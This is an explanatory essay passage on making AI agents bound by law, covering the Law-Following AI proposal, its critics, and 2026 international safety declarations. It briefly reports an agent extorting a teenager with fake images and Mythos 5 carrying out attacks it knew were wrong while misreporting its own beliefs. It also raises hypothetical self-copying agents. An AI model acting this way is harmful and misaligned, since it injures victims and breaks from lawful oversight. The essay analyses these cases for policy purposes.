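All the rules so far bind people, but *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes binding the AI agent as well. The law would treat the agent as a "legal actor," something that can take its own actions and owes duties but has no rights. The agent's developers and users would have to ensure that it refuses to break important laws, such as the core of criminal law, even when its user orders it to.

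Ordinary liability already covers many cases. In one example, criminals tell an AI agent to find people who have made money on cryptocurrency and extort them. The agent threatens a 16-year-old with fake pornographic images and collects $90,000. The criminals are plainly guilty, and courts can convict them even if the law gives the agent no duties.

O'Keefe et al.'s case for binding AI agents themselves is stronger when no person can fairly or practically bear the blame. A user may give a harmless instruction that the agent carries out by criminal means, or the person giving the order may be immune from prosecution. O'Keefe et al. imagine a president who secretly orders military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. A soldier would have a duty to disobey and might also fear prison, but an agent designed only for loyalty would have neither reason to refuse.

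The proposal for law-following AI builds on the law of agency. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, agency law assumes that human agents keep their own duty to obey the law. That duty stops an employer from profiting by handing illegal work to someone else. If an AI agent has no such duty, replacing an employee with software removes a person who might have refused to do illegal work.

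Critics reply that an AI system is a tool. The Ninth Circuit took that view of Perplexity's shopping assistant when deciding who enters a website. O'Keefe et al. accept that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but argue that if a knife could tell it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The comparison is persuasive about what the knife should do, but it doesn't show that the knife needs a legal duty, since the law could instead require manufacturers to make knives that retract.

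In practice, a rule that binds the model is nearly the same as one that binds its developer. The proposal's main sanctions are civil claims and fines against people. Anyone who wants to deploy an agent for high-stakes work, especially in government, would first have to show that it follows the law. This is a design duty, except that the designer must make the agent obey a large body of existing law instead of a short list of red lines.

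More than forty scholars discussed the idea at Cambridge in August 2025, and O'Keefe et al. report their objections. A recurring one was that calling the agent an actor could draw attention away from the company that built it. O'Keefe et al. insist that developers would remain responsible, and the proposal does not remove a victim's right to sue. Still, a company facing a lawsuit would probably want to tell a jury that the agent broke its own duty.

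Other participants thought the proposal didn't go far enough. To decide fairly whether an agent broke the law, a court might have to give it a lawyer, an appeal and defenses such as self-defense. The workshop report accepts that some rights may be necessary, though far fewer than people have. The court mostly avoids this problem if it judges only the developer, which can hire its own lawyer.

Many laws also require a state of mind. O'Keefe et al. answer that an intention may consist largely of a plan or disposition to pursue some end, which a model could have without feelings. On this view, a model's propensity is fairly close to an intent of its own, but it isn't the intent of whoever holds the model. Participants polled at the workshop split evenly on whether courts should look for a person's real mental state or the one that best explains the person's behavior. For AI, most preferred the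 latter. That seems right given how unreliable Mythos 5's account of its own beliefs was.

Mythos 5 also shows that an agent can know a rule and still find a bad argument for ignoring it, a problem that better legal knowledge won't solve. O'Keefe et al. expect AI to become good at legal reasoning, and they report that a 2025 OpenAI model earned several A+ grades on law school exams. But Mythos 5 went ahead with attacks that it could often recognize as wrong when researchers asked.

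Perfect obedience would also cause problems. People tolerate speed limits partly because the police don't catch everyone, and AI agents that never broke any rule could give obscure laws effects that no legislature intended. O'Keefe et al. would concentrate on the most important laws rather than insist on perfect obedience to all of them.

The opposite worry is that existing law permits too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when a person does them but damaging when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. A citizen may request records from a government office every week, but a million agents doing so every minute could shut the office down without breaking any rule about requests. Self-copying is a clearer case because no criminal code forbids people to copy themselves. A law-following agent would avoid it only if it broke some other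 rule, such as the law on computer access, so legislatures would still need to make self-copying a red line.

Yet the proposal addresses a real problem. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a company entirely with AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. Whatever the law calls those agents, their conduct will either comply with the law or break it. A regulator needs some way to describe that conduct, and the phrase "would be a crime if a person did it" does so without making the agent a defendant.

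### What governments have agreed

By December 2026, governments had reached no binding international agreement on AI red lines, although the campaign launched in 2025 had asked for one by the end of 2026. The only binding treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention opened for signature in 2024, covers AI in general. Schwab and colleagues found nothing in it about losing control of advanced systems or about AI helping with weapons of mass destruction.

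On September 21, 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. According to Hindustan Times (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and the European Commission, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The endorsing leaders want mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to consider creating a body that would write standards, help verify compliance and convene governments whenever an AI system passes a specified capability threshold.

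The September call treats a capability threshold as a reason to meet, not as a ban on holding the model. This is sensible because testers can get the measurement wrong, and an unnecessary meeting does far less harm than an unnecessary ban. But the call isn't binding and doesn't define the thresholds.

France, which hadn't signed, held its own meeting on November 9. President Macron brought together about fifty participants in Paris and online. They included leaders from Britain, Canada, Japan and five other countries, the US Treasury secretary, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The list in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) doesn't include China. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety, which the French presidency described as the first declaration of its kind to include commitments from companies.

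The Paris Call gives developers and governments different jobs:

- Developers of advanced models promise to disclose known capabilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, build in ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight.
- Governments promise to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, and to open secure channels for whistleblowers.
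- Both will work toward a common framework for evaluation and publish the results that aren't sensitive. They will also improve warnings about serious incidents, including possible losses of control.

The developers' promises are design duties, and the governments' promise about damage could lead to liability. ABC Color reports no commitment against possessing a model with any particular ability. Macron said that participants had agreed on holding developers accountable, as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). For now that overstates the agreement, because the French communiqué sets no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, 2026).

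Cross-border liability will be especially hard to settle. If an American company's agent runs on a server in Ireland and shuts down a hospital in Kenya, each country might apply a different rule about who must pay. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister stressed after the Paris meeting that states could supervise models in different ways. Britain plans to put AI at the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027 and to advance work on international standards, according to the UK Government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).
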